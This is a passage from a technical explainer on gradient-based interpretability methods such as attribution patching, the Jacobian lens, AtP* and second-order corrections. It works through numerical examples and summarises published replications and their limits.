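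$$M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{corr}})$$

We subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one and take the dot product with the gradient at the corrupted run. This is gradient × input with the change in activation replacing the input.

Take a component whose activation is two numbers, and suppose the rest of the network computes the metric as $a_1 a_2 - 3$. The calculation needs three passes:

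1. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives the activation (1.5, 3).
2. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives the activation (1, 2) and a metric of −1.
3. A backward pass from the corrupted metric gives the gradient (2, 1).

The activation changes by (0.5, 1), so the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. Real patching would raise the metric from −1 to 1.5, an effect of 2.5. The estimate is 0.5 too low because the two numbers are multiplied together, while the gradient treats their changes separately. The same three passes also give the clean activation, corrupted activation and gradient of every other component, so scoring those takes only a little arithmetic.

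Nanda estimates the savings for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. With 64 numbers per head, each layer has 25 heads, which makes 1,200 heads in all. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore requires 120,000 forward passes to patch every head at every position. He counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so attribution patching costs about four, and is about 30,000 times cheaper. (Skipping the gradients of the weights reduces the cost to about three, and the ratio rises to 40,000.)

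He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because patching can be done more efficiently. We could patch each head at all positions at once, which takes 1,200 passes, and then patch the 20 most important heads position by position, which takes 2,000 more. Attribution patching would still take about 800 times less compute, and the two-stage search might miss a head whose effects at different positions cancel.

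### Small patches and large ones

Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on the John and Mary prompts. The two agreed well for the outputs of attention heads, for the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside them, and for most whole layers. The estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP.

He mostly blames the size of the change relative to the rest of the stream, which matters because of layer normalisation. Consider a simplified normalisation that divides a vector by its length, so (10, 0) becomes (1, 0). Adding the small vector (0, 1) changes the result to about (0.995, 0.0995), close to the gradient's prediction of (1, 0.1). Replacing the whole vector with (0, 10) changes the result to (0, 1), but the gradient predicts (1, 1). The gradient misses the loss of the first entry because, at (10, 0), a small change to that entry only affects the vector's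 length, which the division removes. Patching a single head is usually like the small addition, while patching the residual stream replaces the whole vector.

Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and recommends actually patching the highest-scoring components before drawing conclusions. For this use, a false alarm requires one extra forward pass. A component that matters but scores near zero is a worse problem, because a researcher who checks only the highest-scoring components will never test it. Later researchers have measured how often such errors occur and proposed corrections.

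### Which scores add up?

Within a layer, the scores of the heads add up to the score of the whole attention layer. All the heads add their outputs to the residual stream at the same point, so the metric has the same gradient $g$ with respect to each output. If two heads change by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, then

$$(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)\cdot g = \Delta_1\cdot g + \Delta_2\cdot g$$

A head's score over all positions is likewise the sum of its scores at each position, so a researcher can start with whole layers and break their scores down later.

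The estimated effect of patching several components together is the sum of their individual scores, but the actual effect may not equal that sum. Suppose the metric is the product of two heads' outputs, which are both 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Each head scores 0, so the estimated effect of patching both is 0, but patching both raises the metric by 1.

Adding scores from different layers can overstate the total change in the metric, even in a network where the gradient exactly predicts the effect of changing each component. Suppose an early component outputs $x$, a later one outputs $y = 2x$, and the metric is $y$. If $x$ is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, the metric rises by 2. The early component's score is 1 × 2 = 2 and the later one's is 2 × 1 = 2, for a total of 4. The later component changed because the early one did, so the sum counts the same effect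 twice.

### Connections between components

A list of important heads doesn't show which ones pass information to each other. To find that out, we can patch a single connection, giving one later component the clean output of an earlier one while every other component still receives the corrupted output. For a connection from $u$ to $v$, the estimate becomes

$$(u_{\text{clean}} - u_{\text{corr}})\cdot \nabla_{\text{in}(v)} M$$

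where $\text{in}(v)$ is the input to $v$. We can imagine giving $v$ its own copy of the residual stream and taking the gradient with respect to that copy alone. For example, suppose $u$ rises from 0 to 1, affects the metric directly with a slope of 3, and also affects it through $v$ with a slope of 2. The two connections score 3 and 2, which add up to $u$'s own score of 5.

Gradient estimates save more computation for connections than for components, because there are more connections. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The earlier head in each pair can affect the later one's queries, keys or values, so there are 28,512 connections between heads alone. Patching each connection takes a forward pass, but estimating the effects of all of them takes only three passes in total.

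Nanda tried this on the John and Mary prompts. Most of the scores were small, and the largest included some connections researchers had already found by hand. For instance, one head in the middle of the network received information through its values from earlier heads that detect repetition, and affected the queries of later heads that copy a name to the output.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses the formula to find circuits. Its method, edge attribution patching, scores every connection (an edge of the computation graph) and discards those with the smallest absolute scores. The paper compares this method with ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections one at a time and measures the effect. It tests whether each method recovers circuits that people had worked out by hand for a few tasks, including the one with the names. Edge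 attribution patching did better on average across the tasks.

Surprisingly, the estimate beat the measurement it approximates. One possible reason is that ACDC tests each connection after removing others, so an early mistake can affect later decisions. The circuits found by hand may also be wrong or incomplete, so a method that matches them may not have found what the model uses. The result is good evidence that gradients help narrow a search, but weaker evidence that the remaining circuit is correct.

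Another version, for attention weights, needs no corrupted prompt. It multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate the effect of setting the weight to zero. Nanda found that this quickly picked out many of the important heads, but it may also highlight connections that only help the model detect that a name is needed.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Heads and neurons are not always the best units, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

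$$a = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i$ is its strength, and $\varepsilon$ is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. On any one input, $f_i$ is zero for most directions. Researchers call these directions features. Below, they are called "sparse features" to distinguish them from features of the input.

By the chain rule, the derivative of the metric with respect to $f_i$ is $d_i \cdot \nabla_a M$, so the estimated effect of patching one sparse feature is

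$$(f_{i,\text{clean}} - f_{i,\text{corr}})\,(d_i\cdot\nabla_a M)$$

With a gradient of (2, 1), a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a strength that rises from 0 to 2, the score is 2 × (1.2 + 0.8) = 4. A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of directions, so patching each one is slow.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such scores in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to find the sparse features behind a model's behaviour and the connections between them. They gave the error $\varepsilon$ a score of its own. Without it, the scores would leave out whatever the dictionary had missed, and a circuit could look complete when it wasn't. In one application, they had a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies but relied on gender, because the two always went together in its training data. After a person had looked through the highest-scoring sparse features and switched off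 those that seemed irrelevant to the profession, the classifier relied on gender much less. (Attribution graphs connect sparse features in a similar way, while holding the attention weights fixed.)

### The Jacobian lens

All these scores describe one prompt or a small set of similar ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used gradients for a different purpose, to describe the contents of an activation in words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how small changes to the residual stream $r$ at layer $\ell$ affect the residual stream at the last layer:

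$$J_\ell = \mathbb E_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial r_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial r_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average is over the position $t$ of the change, every position $t'$ from $t$ onward, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. For most experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, the researchers stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, then apply the model's usual normalisation and unembedding, which ranks all the tokens in the vocabulary.

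Computing the Jacobian takes one backward pass per number in the final residual vector for every prompt. But the researchers only have to compute it once for each model, and each reading then takes one matrix multiplication per layer. An older method, the logit lens, skips $J_\ell$ and applies the unembedding directly. It therefore assumes that a middle layer represents a concept in the same direction as the last layer, which is often a poor assumption early in the network.

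The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from its use in one particular context. Suppose that raising an activation changes the logits of "basketball" and "Chicago" at rates of 3 and 4 in one context, and 1 and −4 in another. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens associates the activation only with "basketball" and misses its effect on "Chicago" in both contexts. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, the averaged vector for a token is still the direction that raises its score fastest on average, to a first approximation.

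Averaging over later positions matters because a model may prepare information long before using it. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited, Nanda gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

### Testing the readings

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, Gurnee and colleagues expressed part of the activation as an amount of the "spider" vector and an amount of the "ant" vector. They then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

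Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This makes it more likely that the model used the concept to work out the answer, and less likely that the swap worked only because the "spider" vector contained some of the answer "8".

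They also tried other interventions:

- Exchanging "France" for another country, and similar swaps for months, animals and numbers, gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.
- Adding a vector such as "lightning" while the model read a question about injected thoughts made it report the corresponding concept in most trials.
- Removing the ten most active lens vectors at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but had little effect on tasks such as classifying sentiment.

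The first experiment in this list and the swaps on two-step questions are more persuasive than the others. The lens finds directions that make a word more likely, so it isn't surprising that adding "lightning" can make a model output "lightning". But after "spider" was changed to "ant", the model still had to do a further calculation to produce 6.

Another experiment shows why a reading needs this kind of test. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing the "Spanish" representation with "French" changed the language the model named, but the continuation stayed in Spanish. The model therefore relied on that representation in only one of the two tasks.

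### Limits and replications

The lens can only show concepts that have a token of their own. Its output is an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may appear together without showing how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't make sense of some readings, and that readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. They don't know whether the averaged Jacobian misses content in those layers that the model could put into words, or whether there is none. They therefore don't claim that watching the lens would reveal every harmful plan.

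*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports Ostrow and colleagues' finding that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across contexts. This bias is expected given the averaging, and it means that a concept's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Independent researchers have replicated some of the results. The most extensive rerun is in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which repeated eleven kinds of experiment on three other models:

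| Swap | Original success rate | Success rates in the three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Concept the model reports | 88% | 69%, 80% and 98% |
| Intermediate concept in a two-step question | 54% to 70% | 52%, 29% and 6% |
| Concept shared by several kinds of question | 40% | 42%, 38% and 13% |

The swaps worked well for reports, but their success on two-step questions varied greatly. The two-step experiments provide the best evidence of hidden reasoning, and this variation means their original success rates may not hold for other models.

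Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some findings. His group used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. On some of the prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. That would also happen if the model didn't reason from "France" to "Paris" but had a general notion of "Frenchness" that contributed to both. He still finds the original evidence against this explanation convincing.

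Other tests compared only the lenses' readings. On one spider prompt in Gemma 3 4B, *J-Space* (2026) found that the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the lenses on Minerva-7B by searching for answers present inside the model but missing from its output. In the later middle layers, the Jacobian lens found 25 cases and the logit lens found 21.

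*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found the opposite. The logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 Medium. The author, who describes himself as a beginner, mostly measured how well each lens recovered the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues also found that their lens was the worst at this, but they don't regard it as the lens's purpose. The replication used only 30 to 150 text sequences, but that may not explain the result, since their original lens beat its rivals with as few as 10 prompts. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is harder to dismiss. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the J-lens's correction may have had little to improve.

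## How closely do gradient estimates match real interventions inside a network?

Researchers can test attribution patching by comparing its estimates with the effects of real patches. In published tests, the estimates usually rank components well enough to narrow the search for important ones. But they sometimes miss an important component, and in one robot-control model they were almost unrelated to the measured effects.

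### Why an important component can score near zero

The language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token, which is far too many to patch one by one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, therefore use attribution patching as a filter, as Nanda recommends, and actually patch only the highest-scoring components. They focus on false negatives, which are components that have a large effect but score too low to be patched.

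Saturated attention is a common cause of false negatives. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first position's score before the softmax is 6 higher than the second's. The softmax then gives the first position a weight of 0.998. Patching the first position's key changes the difference from 6 to −2, and the weight falls by 0.88 to 0.119. But the softmax is almost flat at a difference of 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the fall is only 0.02.

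The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the metric directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. When these effects nearly cancel, a small relative error in estimating one of them becomes a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but makes the indirect effect 10% too strong, at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

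### The two repairs in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues call their improved method AtP\*. They patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean run and take the gradient in the clean run, which is the reverse of the direction in Nanda's example. To deal with saturated attention, they recompute the softmax with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for what comes after it:

$$(w_{\text{patched}} - w_{\text{clean}})\cdot \nabla_w M$$

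Here $w$ is the vector of attention weights. If the metric in the example is 4 times the first position's weight, plain attribution patching estimates an effect of −0.08. The repaired estimate equals the true effect, −3.51. In a real network, the layers after the softmax are not linear, so the repaired estimate is still approximate. For all the queries and keys together, the repair takes less computation than two forward passes.

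To deal with cancellation, AtP\* computes the scores repeatedly, each time dropping one layer by setting the gradient through it to zero. It then adds up the absolute values of these scores and divides by one less than the number of layers. Suppose the component with an estimated direct effect of 10 and indirect effect of −9.9 is in the first layer of a three-layer model, and its indirect effect passes entirely through the second. Dropping the first layer removes the component's own output, so its score is 0. Dropping the second gives 10, and dropping the third leaves the score at 0.1. The final score is 10.1/2 = 5.05, which is too high, but verification will correct that. In a 36-layer model, 34 of the scores would be 0.1 and the final score would be 0.38. This is still below the true effect of 1, so the correction can be too weak in a deep model.

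Layer dropping needs one backward pass per layer, or about half that if some results are reused. As evidence that it fixes cancellation, Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons whose rankings it improved most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

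"AtP\*: An efficient and scalable method for localizing LLM behaviour to components" tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching clearly beat every gradient-free method tested, such as patching random subsets or blocks of components. AtP\*, the paper's modified version, generally found the remaining important components sooner. For attention components on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

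Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the clean and corrupted prompts were unrelated pieces of text, so it doesn't need carefully matched pairs. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of dropping layers, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. In that setting, the paper recommends the softmax repair alone for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

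These tests are good evidence that gradients help find important components, but they measured rankings, so they don't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are. AtP\* also isn't guaranteed to find every important component. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the low-scoring components, then comparing the average effect of the subsets that include a given component with the average effect of those that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the missed effects if the components' effects roughly add up.

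### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the size of the error. Let $\delta$ be the change in the activation and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation. The Taylor expansion gives

$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The first term measures how much the metric curves in the direction of the patch. The remainder $\Phi(\delta)$ is at most proportional to the cube of the patch's length if the second derivatives don't change too abruptly along the patch.

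Suppose $M(a) = a + a^2/2$ and we patch $a$ from 0 to 1, so $\delta = 1$. The gradient at 0 is 1, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 1, but the true effect is $M(1) - M(0) = 1.5$. The second derivative is 1, so the curvature term is 0.5. Adding it to the estimate gives exactly 1.5, with no remainder, because $M$ has no cubic or higher terms.

Dividing the curvature term by the estimate gives the reliability score:

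$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\text{estimate}|}$$

In the example the score is 0.5, so the curvature term is half as large as the estimate. A score near 1 means that the curvature term could double the estimate or cancel it. For instance, patching $a$ from 0 to −2 gives an estimate of −2 and a curvature term of 2, so the score is 1 and the true effect is 0.

The Hessian of an activation with 1,000 numbers has a million entries, but a program can compute the curvature term without writing them down. It first computes the gradient $g$, then backpropagates through the single number $g \cdot \delta$ to get the vector $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product. The dot product of this vector with $\delta$ is $\delta^{\top}H\delta$. For the earlier metric $a_1a_2 - 3$, patched from (1, 2) to (1.5, 3), $g \cdot \delta$ is $0.5a_2 + a_1$. Its gradient is (1, 0.5), and the dot product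 with (0.5, 1) is 1. Adding half of this raises the estimate from 2 to the true value of 2.5.

If the patch is large, the remainder matters too, so Zhang and Wang divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at each one. This shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$. For $M(a) = a^3$, patched from 1 to 2, the true effect is 7. The gradient alone gives 3, a one-step correction gives 6, and a two-step correction gives 6.75, so doubling the steps cuts the error from 1 to 0.25.

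The attention example shows why several steps may be necessary. Its reliability score is about 4, which correctly indicates that the estimate of −0.08 is unreliable. A one-step correction only changes the estimate to −0.39, because the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the steep part of the softmax further along. Five steps give −3.68, close to the true −3.51.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

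Calculating only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function takes less compute than including the layers after it, but it doesn't give a useful correction to the gradient estimate. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Corrections based on local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. One possible reason is that local curvature misses the nonlinearity of later layers. For example, if a neuron passes its input on unchanged and a later layer squares it, the local curvature is 0 but the network's curvature is 2.

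Zhang and Wang argue that this explains why earlier repairs, including AtP\*, are incomplete. They are partly right, because recomputing a softmax can't correct for curvature in later layers. But AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly instead of approximating its curvature, and its other repair does involve later layers. They left AtP\* out of their main comparison because it works at a different level of detail, so they haven't shown which method is more accurate.

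### How much the correction helps

Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. The names task uses prompts like the earlier ones about John and Mary. In the facts task, the model completes a factual statement, and the corrupted prompt has a random token in the third position.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
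|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |

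The five-step correction removed more than 80% of the error on the names task in GPT-2, Qwen and Llama. On Pythia, a one-step correction more than doubled the error because the patches were too large for a single step. On the facts task, even five steps left most of the error.

The remaining errors are puzzling. By completeness, integrated gradients computed separately for each head along the path of its patch should equal the true effect, given enough points. But on the Pythia names task, the error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.77% with about four times the computation. Either the metric changes very abruptly along these paths, or the estimates differ from the measured effects for a reason unrelated to the number of points. The second-order term therefore can't be the main source of error in every model and task.

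Large errors in the size of estimated effects don't always ruin their ranking. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attribution patching and real patching was 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts, despite an error of 51.71% for its top heads, but it was as low as 0.35 on Pythia-410M. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect on the names task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score of 1.32 had flagged the estimate as doubtful, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

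In a broader test on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 for the reliability score flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the components with a relative error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. The flag is therefore useful for deciding which estimates to check, but it is a poor basis for rejecting one.

### What the correction costs

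The five-step correction and integrated gradients with 10 points each take about 10 backward passes per head. They tied on seven of nine combinations of model and task, and the correction was more accurate on the other two. On the Pythia names task, the correction also did slightly better than integrated gradients with 35 points, using less than a third as many backward passes.

For models with 8 billion or more parameters, Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible because it would take about 25 days on one GPU for each task. The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours. But they also ran the five-step correction on these models, and they report that it needs as many backward passes as integrated gradients with 10 points. The saving comes from using one step instead of five or ten, when one step is accurate enough.

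A more serious objection is that correcting the estimate for a head takes more computation than measuring the head's true effect, because the correction needs extra backward passes for each head, while activation patching needs only one forward pass. Activation patching was feasible even on Zhang and Wang's largest models, where they used it to measure the true effects of all the heads and calculate the errors above.

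One paper proposes scoring every component and correcting only those with high reliability scores, and reports 97% of the full benefit for 28% of the computation. But computing the score requires a Hessian-vector product, which already supplies the one-step correction, so for that correction the 28% must exclude the computation of the scores. Flagging components could save computation for multi-step corrections. The analysis is more convincing as an explanation of why the estimates fail than as a replacement for patching the doubtful components.

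### Averaging between the two prompts

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, is a cheaper way to look beyond one point. Hanna and colleagues proposed it in 2024. It scores the connections between components, as edge attribution patching does, but averages the gradient over $m$ inputs on the line between the corrupted prompt's embeddings and the clean prompt's:

$$(u_{\text{clean}} - u_{\text{corr}})\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\text{in}(v)} M\Big|_{\,x_{\text{corr}} + \frac{k}{m}(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corr}})}$$

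Each of the $m$ backward passes computes gradients for all the connections at once. Computing integrated gradients separately for each head would take $m$ backward passes per head, or 1,440 passes for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small when $m = 10$.

EAP-IG changes the whole input along the line, so all the components change together, and the average doesn't approach the effect of patching one component. Suppose again that the metric is the product of two heads' outputs, which are both 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, and that both rise steadily along the line. The derivative with respect to each output rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. EAP-IG therefore splits the credit equally and gives each head a score of 0.5, which is better than the 0 that the gradient gives in the corrupted run. But 0.5 matches neither intervention, because restoring one head in the corrupted run has no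 effect and corrupting one head in the clean run lowers the metric by 1.

A method's accuracy for single components is a poor guide to how well it finds circuits, so an inaccurate gradient estimate can still be a good way to choose a circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, chose to study EAP and its variants because they are widely used and have state-of-the-art results in identifying sparse circuits. GIM, which changes the softmax gradient, is designed to do well on the circuit-level measures of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025). Zhang and Wang found it significantly less accurate than attribution patching for individual heads on 12 of 13 model-task combinations, but they don't take this as evidence against using GIM for circuits.

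EAP-IG also has a newer competitor that needs no corrupted prompts. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compute gradients with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions that these gradients share. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, they report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants, though both models are small and they ran the comparison themselves. They have a good reason to avoid corrupted prompts, because earlier studies they cite found that different ways of corrupting the same prompts can lead to systematically different circuits.

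### A robot model where the estimates failed

Most of these tests used language models, but Wulff and Cangelosi's *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) tested attribution patching on two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They corrupted the instructions in five ways, such as replacing words with synonyms, swapping "left" with "right", or deleting the text. They then patched the self-attention output of selected layers, using the model's error in predicting the movement in a recorded demonstration as the metric.

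The correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, and the latter is not statistically significant. The rank correlations were 0.972 and 0.097, respectively, so attribution patching was not useful for π0.5 even as a filter.

The worst errors came from instructions with reversed directions. In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching estimated effects close to zero or slightly positive, while the measured effects were strongly negative. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation to 0.251, which was still not significant, so they were only part of the problem. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that non-linear effects build up over the layers after the patch. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the estimates were so good for GR00T. The two models differ in several ways, including how language reaches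 the part that plans movements, so the cause is unknown.

Good results on one model are therefore weak evidence that attribution patching will work on another. It is sensible to run actual patching on a sample of components, including some with low scores, before relying on the remaining estimates. Zhang and Wang mention a method called Guided-AP, which uses a few exact measurements to correct the estimates for other components.

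### Circuits that change with the prompts

Even perfectly accurate estimates would not guarantee a stable circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of patching each connection of GPT-2 Small on the names task, and found that these effects varied widely from one prompt to another. For example, a connection with an effect of 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest would have an average effect of 1, which is wrong for every prompt. The average also depends on which prompts are in the sample. Gradient methods add their own errors, and a cutoff on the scores can turn small differences into different circuits.

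Méloux and colleagues measured the consequences by repeatedly resampling the prompts and rerunning the search for circuits. They also paraphrased prompts, changed how they corrupted them, and varied settings such as whether to combine scores by the mean or the median. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or about 0.33. All the methods produced highly unstable circuits under almost every kind of variation. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes.

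Some of this variation may be real. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, examined how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. The importance of the model's connections depended on which number was longer. So did its accuracy, which in some cases changed by more than 20 percentage points when the lengths were swapped. If the model handles these problems differently, a single circuit for "addition" would hide the difference.

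Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, seem at first to contradict Méloux and colleagues. They used EAP-IG to select the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks for each of 1,000 examples per task. In the median case, 88.6% of the components in an example's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples. When they selected individual neurons instead, the figure was 3.9%.

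The level of detail probably explains much of the contrast. Their models have only 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and MLP blocks are heavily overrepresented in the circuits, making up more than 90% of those that EAP-IG finds in the two Gemma-2 models. Such circuits can be stable because the same large blocks matter for almost every task. Consistent with this, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit.

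The choice of method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG circuits for two tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and from relevance patching, which changes the backward pass, had an index of only 0.23. So either at least one of these methods is a poor guide to which components matter for a task, or they measure different things.

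### Is activation patching the right standard?

All these studies treat the result of activation patching as the true effect. It is the true effect of that particular replacement on the metric, but it may be an inaccurate measure of how much the model normally relies on a component.

Kramár and colleagues note that later components sometimes compensate for a patched one. Patching can therefore rank a component low because its total effect is small, even though its direct effect is large. The direct effect isn't a good substitute, because it is zero for every component that acts only through later ones, including all those at earlier positions in the prompt. A component that responds only to one name may also have a small effect when averaged over prompts, even if it is essential for the prompts that contain that name.

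Patching can also create combinations of activations that never occur naturally. The replacement value comes from a real run, unlike the zeros that some researchers use, but the model may never produce it alongside the other activations. Suppose two heads always have equal outputs, $p$ and $q$, and the metric is

$$M = p + 10\,(p-q)^2$$

Both outputs are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the metric falls from 1 to 0. The squared term is zero in every natural run. But if we patch only one head into the clean run, the two outputs differ and the squared term contributes 10:

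| Patched head | Measured effect | Gradient estimate | Estimate with second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| $q$ | 10 | 0 | 10 |

By the usual standard, the gradient is badly wrong and the correction is perfect. But the gradient estimates add up to −1, the actual difference between the two runs, while the measured effects come entirely from a disagreement that the model never produces by itself. Someone who plans to alter one head needs the measured effects, but the gradient would be more useful for understanding how the model gets from one natural answer to the other.

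The example is artificial. A gradient can also be misleading in the same way, as it was for the earlier model $11x_1 - 10x_2$ with two equal features. Patching both heads together would give −1 and avoid the problem, but it requires knowing which components belong together.

Activation patching is the right standard for testing gradient estimates because attribution patching is meant to predict its result. Agreement between the two shows that the approximation is accurate. Researchers need further evidence to determine whether a component does what they infer from its score, such as patches from several kinds of corrupted prompt, patches of related components together, and predictions about prompts they did not use to find the circuit.

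## What is gained by changing the derivatives used in the backward pass?

Second-order corrections need extra backward passes for each component. We can instead deal with saturation and curvature in a single backward pass by replacing some of the local derivatives with other coefficients. The pass still multiplies along paths and adds up the results, but the total is no longer a gradient, so it doesn't predict the effect of a very small change. It is useful only if the new coefficients predict the larger change we want to explain better than the derivatives do.

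### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to show how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If neuron $j$ computes the sum $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$, a common version called ε-LRP gives input $i$ the relevance

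$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; r_j$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the linear model $3a - 2b + 1$ at (2, 1), the contributions 6, −2 and 1 make up the output of 5. The scores are therefore 6 for $a$ and −2 for $b$, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), partly because gradients can mislead where they are zero. DeepLIFT first runs the network on a baseline and stores the input $\bar z$ to every non-linear function $\phi$. In the backward pass, its Rescale rule then replaces the derivative of $\phi$ with

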